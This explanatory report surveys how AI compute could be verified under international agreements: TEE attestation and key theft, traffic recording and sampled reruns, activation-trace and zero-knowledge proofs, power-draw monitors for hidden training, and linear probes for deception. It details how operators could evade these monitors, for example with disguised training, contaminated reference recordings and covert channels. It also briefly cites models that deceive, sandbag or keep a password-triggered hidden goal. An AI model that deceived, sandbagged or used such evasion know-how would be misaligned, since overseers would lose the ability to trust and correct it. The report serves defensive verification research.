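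An operator who steals the key from one server could use it to sign false reports for others, because a signature shows only that the signer had the key. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but the operator has no reason to disclose it.

Some attacks don't require opening the server. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some recent processors that could let someone with administrator rights compromise a protected virtual machine. The operator has those rights and also decides when to install AMD's fix. The verifier is in a better position than with TEE.fail, because attestation reports include firmware details and she can reject reports from machines still running the old version.

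Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple plans for physical attackers. It takes detailed images of its servers' components before sealing each server with a tamper switch, and it checks them again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Requests also reach the servers without the user's identity, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't direct a chosen person's requests to it. This helps protect individual users from targeted spying, but it doesn't help a verifier who wants to know whether Apple is running the model it has declared. The outside observer is much more useful for that purpose.

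With the second root of trust on Google Cloud, one stolen key shouldn't be enough to compromise the most sensitive components. However, Google makes the Titan chip and runs the data centre, so a verifier who suspects Google would have to rely mainly on other companies' chips, to which Google has physical access.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs to support an international agreement on AI is that outsiders can't properly audit the hardware. TEE.fail adds another problem, which is that an operator that has had a server to itself for a few days could have taken the key and put everything back, and a later inspection might find nothing wrong. To rule this out, the verifier would need to seal or watch the server from before the operator receives it.

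## Recomputing a declared AI workload from recorded traffic

A verifier can record what enters and leaves the data centre, then repeat a random sample of the work on other machines. This avoids depending on signing keys inside the operator's servers. Someone who has a language model's weights, its input and a limited number of settings can redo the calculation and compare the result with the recorded answer.

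*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system of this kind for an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement might, for example, allow only approved models or ban the use of models for fraud. The paper is a working draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released to invite criticism, and the full system has not been built. In the worst case the draft considers, the operator is a government working with all its companies, and the verifier is a rival government that the operator suspects of wanting to steal its weights and its customers' data.

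Cankaya assumes that both sides want to avoid getting caught. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The verifier doesn't have to examine most of the work, as long as the operator can't predict which part she will examine.

### Recording the traffic

The GPUs are divided into groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group communicates with the outside through a monitored network link. As in Cankaya and colleagues' scheme, a tap hashes a copy of the traffic on this link, in batches of packets. The tap's circuits are fixed, so it has no software for an attacker to exploit. It also can't distinguish between prompts, answers and files.

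The tap sends the hashes to the verifier without timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden data. The operator gets a copy of the hashes and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sends nothing else. The operator also relays the signal through its own equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, removing anything hidden in the light itself. The verifier's device gets a copy of the relayed signal and checks that the operator hasn't altered it.

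The operator stores the original traffic and keeps a *manifest*, a list of what the operator claims each run of hashes contains. The basic design does not monitor the faster links between GPUs, since they mostly carry intermediate numbers and would be expensive to tap. This works for serving a model that fits within one group. For training, the monitored area may have to include the whole cluster.

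A tap is of little use if the operator has another way to get data in or out, so the design relies on people and sensors that constantly watch the building's perimeter, its visitors, the tap's cables, and suspicious radio or acoustic signals. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a 140-gigabyte model would take about 35 years, but the same channel could carry about 11 megabytes of text a day, or more than a dozen books.

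An operator could also do hidden work inside a group and keep the results there. To make this harder, the verifier can fill the group's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at random. If the operator has kept some memory free for other work, it has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond for reading local memory. Filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing.

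### Rerunning a random sample

The verifier can check the recorded work at any time while the operator still has the original data. The check takes place in a sealed area inside the operator's own building:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them in over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. At least three small clusters check the data against the hashes and rerun the computation. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier another, and a third party the third.
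4. Each cluster checks the result against the agreed rules, such as the list of approved models.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a result leaves the area only if they agree. If there is a violation, the result may contain no more than the hashes of the suspicious data.

If the operator can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Disagreement between the clusters also triggers an investigation, but a dishonest cluster could cause one on purpose to leak one bit of information to the verifier. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

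Large models need fast GPUs, but both sides may distrust the GPUs available to them. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control each untrusted GPU. The computer gives the GPU the declared input but withholds the output that the operator claims, because a compromised GPU that knew the claimed output could return it without doing the computation.

### How many reruns are enough

Suppose the operator has produced k false outputs, and the verifier reruns a random fraction p of all outputs. Each false output escapes with probability 1 − p, so her chance of catching at least one is:

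1 − (1 − p)^k

If the verifier reruns 0.1% of outputs and 3,000 are false, her chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. Cankaya applies the same formula to the case where 0.1% of outputs are false and the verifier reruns 3,000, which again gives a chance of about 95%. In this version, the chance doesn't depend on the total amount of work, so the number of reruns doesn't have to grow with the data centre.

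| Reruns, all matching | False share ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% |

In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1% of them is 17 million requests. If the operator broke the rules in only 1,000 requests a day, rerunning 10,000 requests daily would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of catching a violation on a given day, and about a 19% chance over a year. Sampling therefore works well against violations that involve many requests, such as serving the public from an unapproved model, but is weak against a few very harmful ones, such as requests for help with a biological weapon.

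The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false output and never raises an alarm about a true one.

### Why honest reruns can differ

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A common 16-bit format can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. If a computer adds 1 to 2,048, it rounds the result back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But if it adds the two 1s first, the total is 2,050.

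A GPU splits long sums among many small processors, and how it splits them depends on the chip, the software and the *batch size*, the number of requests it processes together. A user's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. The difference is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

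Most services also pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. The operator can make these choices repeatable by recording the *seed*, the number from which the software generates them. Alternatively, the verifier can feed the recorded answer back into the model and check that each token was a plausible choice. This is faster than regenerating the answer, because a model can process existing text in one pass.

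Cankaya wants reruns to match exactly. The operator would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split across chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while the service is running, and recording it takes a single number. The operator would also have to avoid code in which the order of additions depends on which processor finishes first. With this information, a program can reproduce the original rounding on a different type of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated such a program on Qwen3 4B, a fairly small language model, but hasn't optimised it for speed.

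The verifier can also accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that does this for customers who pay a cloud company to train a model further on their data and then run it. The company divides the training into blocks, such as four layers of the model over three training steps, and sends the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses blocks to check, and a TEE recomputes them and checks that the results match within a tolerance. Each block fits in the TEE even if the whole model doesn't. But the paper leaves attacks on the TEE out of scope, so the system suits a cloud customer better than a state checking a rival.

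To set a tolerance, a verifier can repeat honest work many times on the permitted hardware and choose a limit just above the largest difference she finds. She should also run known violations, such as a compressed copy of the model, to check that they exceed the limit. Even a well-chosen tolerance can let a dishonest operator hide data in ordinary answers. If the operator can choose between two acceptable tokens once in every hundred tokens, each choice can carry one bit, so a service that produces a trillion tokens a day could smuggle out 1.25 gigabytes a day.

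### Proofs from activation traces

A full rerun needs a machine that can run the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that a client could do on a much smaller computer, because it covers only a few of the model's activations.

The method starts with a public commitment to the model's weights, made with a *Merkle tree*. To build one, a computer hashes every entry in a list, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash is left. Anyone who has that last hash can later check a single entry without seeing the others. For a list of 1,024 entries, the check takes ten additional hashes.

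When a client sends a prompt, the operator returns the answer with a similar commitment to the *trace*, the list of all activations the model computed. The client replies with a random number, which selects one unit in the output layer, then one of the units that feed into it, and so on back to the input. For each unit on this path, the operator must reveal the activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The client redoes the arithmetic for each unit and rejects the answer if a result doesn't match.

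Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single units at random, but found that different models often diverge only in their later layers, so a different model would probably pass a check in an early layer. A complete path connects the output to the input, which the client already knows.

The method's main security property is *other-model soundness*, which means that the client will very probably notice if the operator ran a different model, provided that the model's output is different enough and the operator commits to its real trace. This covers a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but not an operator that makes up an answer and constructs a false trace to support it. Security against any such strategy is called *full soundness*, and the researchers leave it open for language models.

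The first test of the method compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version, whose weights are very similar. The activations differed in every block of layers, by an average of 0.013 in the first and 0.267 in the last. The second test was an attempt to forge traces for the chat model. Over millions of paths, the closest forgery still differed by 0.031.

These figures are somewhat indirect evidence because they measure the distance from the true model's activations, which a client wouldn't have. The client can check only whether the revealed activations are consistent with each other under the committed weights, and a false trace might be far from the true one but still pass that check along many paths.

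The tests also show that a looser tolerance lets more forgeries pass. In one attack on a tiny three-layer network, no forgeries passed at all three layers with a tolerance of 0.0001, but about 12% did at 0.01 and 73.3% at 0.1.

More fundamentally, checking a single path will probably miss a small change. If an operator tampers with one unit in a layer of N units, a random path has only a 1/N chance of including it. With 4,096 units, the width of many layers in Llama-2-7B, the client would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues put the proof for one path at about 3.4 megabytes, so the proofs would total roughly 40 gigabytes if the paths shared no data.

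### Two servers and a referee

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two servers, which gives a stronger guarantee if at least one server is honest. Both run the model on the same input and commit to their traces. If their answers differ, a referee asks both for the entry in the middle of the trace. If the entries match, the first disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first half. The referee keeps halving the range until it finds the first activation on which the servers disagree, then computes that activation itself to see which server is right.

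Each entry also contains a hash of all the earlier activations, so two entries can match only if everything before them matches too. Searching a trace with a billion activations takes about 30 rounds.

This comparison requires an exact match. Two honest servers with different chips could produce different results because of rounding, so the method needs the same control over the order of additions as Cankaya's reruns. Both servers also need the full weights. A company might arrange this with a partner it trusts, but a state would be unlikely to give its best model to a rival.

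### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an operator convince a verifier that it did a calculation correctly without revealing its private data, such as the weights. The verifier wouldn't need a cluster in the operator's building, and Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they become practical. The proofs are slow because they require computationally intensive cryptographic operations for every step of the calculation.

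Anchuri and colleagues compared their method with zkLLM, a 2024 zero-knowledge system for language models. They timed both on the same computer with Llama-2-7B, but took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | Activation trace, one path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment | 388.3 seconds |
| Time to check | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of proof | About 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |

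The activation-trace method produces a proof tens of thousands of times faster than zkLLM, but it checks only one path and reveals some of the weights and activations. zkLLM covers the whole computation and keeps the weights secret. Other zero-knowledge systems can be even slower. According to Cankaya, ZKML took about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a model with only 81 million parameters.

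Even slow proofs are useful if the verifier requests them for a random sample of requests. Cankaya cites a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 108 proofs per GPU per day. In the example fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, each proof might take ten times as long, if the trend from smaller models continues.

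These proofs work with whole numbers, so they cover a close approximation of what the GPU computed. The approximation reduces quality very little: Llama-2-13B's score on one measure of how badly a model predicts text rises from 6.520 to 6.528. But it can produce a different token when two tokens are almost equally likely, so the verifier again needs either a tolerance or a proof that reproduces the GPU's rounding. Cankaya describes such a proof as an open problem.

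### False alarms and unknown data centres

Commenters on the draft disputed whether the system would work in practice. One argued that exact reruns would require control over every library, compiler and piece of custom code, that any update could break them, and that companies would then have a strong incentive to move serious work to unmonitored machines. The draft's author replied that widely used software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them. The author would start with running models, the easier problem, and rely on audits of finished models until there are good ways to verify training.

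The objection about false alarms is harder to answer, and it applies mainly to rules about what people use a model for. Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the recovered text and judge whether the use was forbidden, but they will sometimes be wrong. If an inspector wrongly flags one innocent request in 1,000 and the verifier checks 10,000 requests a day, she will get about ten false alarms a day. If one request in 10,000 breaks the rules, she will also get about one true alarm a day, which looks like the others. An operator could hide its violations among the false alarms and wait for the verifier to stop taking alarms seriously.

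Over 100 days, she would expect about 1,000 false alarms, give or take 30, and would see about 1,100 alarms in total. The excess would suggest cheating only if she knew the false-alarm rate precisely, and even then she wouldn't know which alarms were real. Waiting for an excess also gives up much of the advantage of sampling, which was that a single detection would be enough.

Cankaya acknowledges the problem and proposes testing the system to find the usual causes of false alarms. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends by establishing either a fault or bad faith. Cankaya leaves open what those investigations would involve, as a partly political question. The objection is much weaker against a rule that allows only approved models, because an exact rerun should rarely fail by accident.

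Another critic pointed out that the system can't catch work in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. So the states would need a reliable way to track AI chips, even though the design doesn't require them to trust each other's chips. The author agreed that this is very important but considers it outside the draft's scope, and expects the solutions to be more political than technical. A clean audit is therefore evidence only about sites that the operator has declared or the verifier has found.

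### What a matching rerun proves

When a rerun matches, the verifier knows that the declared model produces the recorded output from the recorded input. A slightly different model could occasionally produce the same tokens, so Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of some activations. If those match too, that is very good evidence that the operator used the declared model for that request.

Like a matching hash, a matching rerun doesn't rule out a hidden aim in the model. If the model deliberately misled a user, it will do so again in the rerun, and only an inspector reading the text might notice. A match also doesn't show how the model would respond to inputs it hasn't received. The draft's threat model includes only governments and companies, not the model itself.

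However, rerunning the model lets the verifier study what happened inside it. The rerun recomputes the activations for a real request on a machine she trusts, and she can examine them with any tool the operator has agreed to allow in the sealed area. If the operator still has the traffic and the weights, she can also return to an old request when researchers develop a better tool. So an operator deciding today how to hide something would have to anticipate future tools.

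## Checking a GPU's work from its supply current

Rerunning recorded work can't expose a job whose data never leaves a group of GPUs, but a meter on the supply cable can register the electricity the job uses. In November 2026, Kimpson tested whether a verifier could use such a meter to check what an operator declares. The verifier owns a current probe clamped to the supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. The operator declares that the GPU only runs inference (answering requests with a finished model) or sits idle, but may secretly train a model on it. The operator controls all the software on the GPU but can't touch the probe.

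Training and inference draw current in different patterns. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three phases. In the forward pass the model processes its input, in the backward pass the GPU calculates how each weight should change, and in the optimiser update it changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. In the paper's recordings, the clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power during the optimiser update, probably because the GPU is waiting for its memory instead of doing arithmetic.

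### Recording the permitted work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two ways of using such signals, which Kimpson takes up. The verifier can collect labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work on her own chips and train a classifier to tell them apart. In a *signature check*, she instead records the signals from permitted work on the operator's chips and later investigates anything that doesn't match. Kimpson tested the signature check and found no earlier test of it that used sensors outside the chip. The check resembles Copilot's check of kernel code, but a current trace never repeats exactly, so the verifier has to measure similarity instead of comparing hashes.

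The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that responds to changes in the current. An oscilloscope samples the coil's output about 200,000 times a second. Software cuts the trace into 5-second windows and reduces the million or so samples in each window to 25 numbers, called *features*. The features describe which frequencies are present and how the signal rises and falls, but not the signal's overall size.

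An *isolation forest*, a standard method for finding unusual items in data, then scores each window. Kimpson built the forest's 500 trees from 680 windows of declared work, in which the model was generating tokens or reading prompts, or the GPU was idle. Each tree repeatedly splits the windows at a random value of a randomly chosen feature. An unusual window tends to end up alone after only a few splits, so a window that the trees isolate quickly gets a high score. This is a *one-class* model, because it learns only what declared work looks like and needs no examples of training workloads.

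Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the value exceeded by 5% of 340 separate windows from another day. Half of those windows were token generation and half were idle. When the system monitors a GPU continuously, a new window starts every second and overlaps the previous ones. The alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows score above the threshold, and ends after five in a row score below it.

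### What the monitor detected

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The recordings included ordinary training and five groups of disguised training, in which the operator mixed training with declared work or altered the training's timing or power use. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in every disguised group, although the forest had not been trained on any disguised training.

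Kimpson tested continuous monitoring by embedding episodes of training, each lasting between 5.1 seconds and 4 minutes, in work declared as inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds after the first training step. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably left over from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detections only in recordings where the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. All 188 episodes used the same general type of disguise.

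The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated tokens for less than half an hour. It raised no alarms during token generation, which over so short a time is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour. The test included no declared prompt reading, so it gives no false-alarm rate for that part of inference.

Even the single false alarm during idle time could be a problem at a larger site, because 1,000 idle GPUs would produce about 120 an hour at the same rate. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. Inspectors could not investigate 120 anomalies an hour, so a large site would need a stricter alarm rule or a way to combine alarms.

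The scores were also close together. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in the hidden run most similar to declared work was 0.658, slightly above the threshold. The operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector, and one that did would need to lower its scores only slightly to avoid detection. The experiment also used one GPU and one model of 168 million parameters. A commercial operator may serve many models under changing demand and would have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

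### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on a reference made of two sets of recordings, one used to build the forest and one used to set the threshold. Kimpson altered each set to see how the check would fail.

If the inspectors record token generation but forget idle time, the forest will classify an idle GPU as unusual. In Kimpson's test, a monitor with this fault was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. He calls this a *loud* failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and make new recordings.

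If idle time is missing from the data used to fit the forest but present in the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor fails silently. The idle windows get very high scores, so the threshold has to rise until most of them fall below it. In the test it rose from 0.569 to 0.786. Training scored lower than idle time, so it fell below the threshold too, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so the verifier would have had no reason to doubt it from its alarms alone.

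She can expose this fault with a *positive control*, a known case of the thing she is looking for. She has the GPU run some training and checks that the monitor flags it. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of the windows of known training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%.

A positive control can miss another silent failure, in which the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the work used to set the threshold. The threshold is set so that 5% of the recorded windows score above it, so once about 5% of them contain training, it rises into the range of training scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340, the check missed every window of the hidden run most similar to declared work. It still flagged at least 99.66% of the windows of ordinary training, which scored higher, so a control that used ordinary training would have missed the failure. The control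 has to be as similar to declared work as the hidden training is, and a verifier who doesn't know how the operator might hide its training can't be sure she has chosen such a control.

Training can also contaminate the recordings used to build the forest. When training made up 7% of the recordings, the check stopped flagging a run that updated all of a model's weights. It still flagged every window of a run that used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. A verifier who used only LoRA as her control would have missed this failure, so she should use several kinds of training.

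Controls can test the reference afterwards, but it's better to prevent contamination. Kimpson says the verifier must witness the recordings and needs conditions under which the operator cannot train, but gives no procedure for ensuring this. He compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template came from a real warhead.

The recordings should also cover several days. In a smaller test, a reference built from a few minutes of one run flagged 29% of token generation from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run.

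### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

Gargiulo and Kulp used the same type of GPU and probe to test a classifier. They recorded 930 five-second traces of undisguised work, sampled about 10 million times a second, from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier first separates AI from non-AI work, then separates AI training from inference. It was 97% accurate on models left out of its training data.

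They also recorded four types of disguised training, then trained the classifier on three types at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the types, but only 48–88% for the other. Adding a rule based on the dip in power during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so they would delay an operator even if they escaped detection.

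A classifier can also fail on permitted work that differs from its training examples. Kimpson rebuilt two classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and applied them to his own recordings. The classifier trained with disguised examples flagged every window in which the model was legitimately processing prompts. The one trained without them flagged only 2.4% of those windows, but it missed an entire hidden training run. Kimpson's versions were less accurate than the originals even on the original traces, so differences in measurement may explain some of these errors.

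A classifier that Kimpson trained on recordings from the monitored GPU itself did nearly as well as the signature check. The main difference was on undeclared non-AI work, where the classifier raised no alarm and the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are false under a rule that bans only training, but correct under an agreement that requires the operator to declare everything it runs. Kimpson's results don't show that the signature check is harder to evade, because he didn't test the type of disguise that worked best in the earlier studies.

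### Readings that pass through the host's driver

GPUs report their own power readings, so a verifier can get them without a probe. Software on the host can request them through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which is part of the GPU's driver software. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine NVML readings, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, taken once per second. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of data from nine GPU models. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but detection fell to 43–87% on disguises that were designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier and that it had not been trained on.

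Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical limits give the verifier an advantage. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it. An operator can spread this energy use over time, but can't avoid it without training less. But total energy alone doesn't show whether a GPU has trained on a little text or run inference on a lot, so the classifier also needs the pattern of energy use over time.

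The results depend on genuine readings. An operator that controls the host can invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work, and a better classifier would not solve this problem. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them to prevent substitution or replay, and checks that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy mechanism of this kind.

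A GPU's power readings can be incomplete even when nobody has falsified them. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with measurements from a smart plug at the wall during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. During ordinary work, the two rose and fell almost together. During some disguised training, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80, because the disguise put a heavy load on the main processor. The plug measured this extra power, but the GPU's readings couldn't include it.

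Reported utilisation can be misleading too. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, ran a workload meant to imitate cryptocurrency mining on an NVIDIA L40S. The GPU drew 87 watts, about twice its idle power, while reporting 0% utilisation of its computing units. They treat this combination as a sign of mining, but their inference workload also showed 0% utilisation, so utilisation did not distinguish the two workloads. They propose stacking a separate security chip on the AI chip to monitor it directly, but they took these readings through the host's operating system.

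Performance counters give a more detailed view of a GPU's work, including how many instructions it executes and how often it reads memory. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams et al., 2025) compares these counts with recordings of trusted programs. Because GPU programs rarely run in exactly the same way twice, it divides each program into marked segments and checks each one separately. In controlled conditions, it detected up to 100% of four kinds of attack, with a false alarm rate as low as 0%. But it is designed to catch a remote attacker without special privileges, and it assumes that nobody can tamper with the counters. Administrators also often disable the counters, and NVIDIA's confidential mode turns them off.

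Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted readings. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh puzzle and times the answer, which should arrive late if the GPU is busy with other work. This resembles Kennell and Jamieson's timed test of a suspect PC, but the puzzles target the GPU's matrix arithmetic or its memory. Solving them uses GPU time and power. Monfared and colleagues describe the timings as rough indicators of use, not proof.

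### From one GPU to a data centre

Putting a fast probe on every GPU in a large data centre would be a big job. A meter on the building's supply is easier to install, but it combines the signals of many machines and may take only about ten readings a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a pattern slow enough for such a meter to detect. When many GPUs train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at that rate.

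This rhythm drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest GPU. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a changing frequency. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Only one of eight disguises, in its extreme form, evaded the method. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model.

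These results come entirely from simulated data centres, and the researchers made some of the assumptions about inference power themselves. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training, so another program with a similar cycle would also trigger it.

Measuring how much hidden computation took place is harder than detecting whether any did, because the energy an operation uses varies. Suppose the operator declares 100 units of work, and each unit can legitimately use between 2 and 3 joules. The verifier has to accept a total of up to 300 joules. If the operator does the declared work with 200 joules, it can use the other 100 for 50 hidden units at 2 joules each.

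*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* formalizes this reasoning as a limit on hidden work and estimates it from measurements on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a shorter number format that the chip processes faster. This upper limit is cautious, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the verifier can rerun the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, and the agreement adds further restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059 in the strictest case.

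*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, takes a similar view. It includes power measurements among its methods for checking how data centres use their chips, but says measurements at the perimeter provide only some clues. It says inspectors would likely need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and in-person visits to be reasonably sure that no restricted work is taking place.

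### What the current reveals

The supply current mainly reveals what kind of work a GPU is doing, and sometimes only whether the work matches the declaration. Kimpson's scores for hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI work all fell in the same narrow range, so a high score didn't show which was running. The check also flagged a training run that discarded every update and left the model unchanged, so an alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model.

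These experiments also didn't try to identify which model was running. Kimpson used only one model, and Gargiulo and Kulp wanted their classifier to work regardless of the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used other physical measurements to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 study that inferred a network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A verifier might be able to use such methods to check which model an operator runs, but the operator would then have good reason to fear that the verifier's probe could be used to steal the model.

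The signature check and the classifiers don't examine what a model's activations represent. A model answering a question truthfully and one answering it deceptively are both doing inference, so a monitor that accepts inference will accept both.

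## Probes on a language model's activations

A truthful answer and a deceptive one can draw the same current and look alike as text. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that researchers trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having a hidden goal. The model kept denying it under hostile questioning and confessed only when the questioner typed a password. A verifier who didn't know the password and hadn't noticed the odd word would have found nothing wrong in the text.

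Activations are another possible source of evidence. Ferrara's probe, described in the first section, used them to detect alterations that the models could not report. A probe for deception works the same way but is trained on different examples.

### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* takes *h*, the vector of activations that one layer outputs for a token, multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

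score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the probe's list of weights and b is the constant. The function σ turns a total of 0 into 0.5, a large positive total into almost 1, and a large negative total into almost 0. The probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't change the model's own weights.

To fit w and b, researchers run the model on texts they have labelled deceptive (1) or honest (0) and record the activations. A simple fitting method starts with w and b at zero, so every example scores 0.5. The error for each example is its label minus its score. The method multiplies each activation vector by its error, adds the results to w, adds the errors to b, and repeats.

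Suppose the activation vector had only two numbers. The deceptive examples are (3, 1) and (2, 0), and the honest ones are (1, 2) and (0, 1). At the start, the error is 0.5 for each deceptive example and −0.5 for each honest one, so the first round gives:

w = 0.5 × (3, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 2) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2, −1)

The four errors add up to zero, so b stays at 0. The probe now gives these scores:

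| Activation | Label | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Deceptive | 5 | 0.993 |
| (2, 0) | Deceptive | 4 | 0.982 |
| (1, 2) | Honest | 0 | 0.500 |
| (0, 1) | Honest | −1 | 0.269 |

More rounds would improve the fit, but a threshold of 0.9 already separates the two groups. A new reply with the activation (2, 1) has a total of 3 and a score of 0.953, so the probe flags it.

An activation of (4, 3) also has a total of 5, the same as (3, 1). The probe measures only how far an activation lies along one direction. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, so activations can differ in many ways and still get the same score.

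### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), they trained their probe on responses about simple facts, comparing the activations when the model was told to be honest with those when it was told to be dishonest. They then applied it to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

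In later tests, probes of this kind often flagged fiction and role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* suggests that they may partly detect a broader difference, such as the one between factual and creative writing. That would fit the training data, since a model that follows an instruction to lie about a simple fact also has to make something up.

One remedy is to train on many kinds of falsehood. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a *knowing falsehood*, a statement that the model believes is false. This definition excludes true but misleading statements and doesn't require intent to deceive. Applying it means establishing what the model believes, so the training set mostly uses cases where the transcript makes this clear, such as when a tool returns one result and the model reports another.

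Many of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" When the researchers use the probe, they add a question like this and fill in the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The result is the difference between the two probe scores, so anything the rest of the conversation adds to both cancels out.

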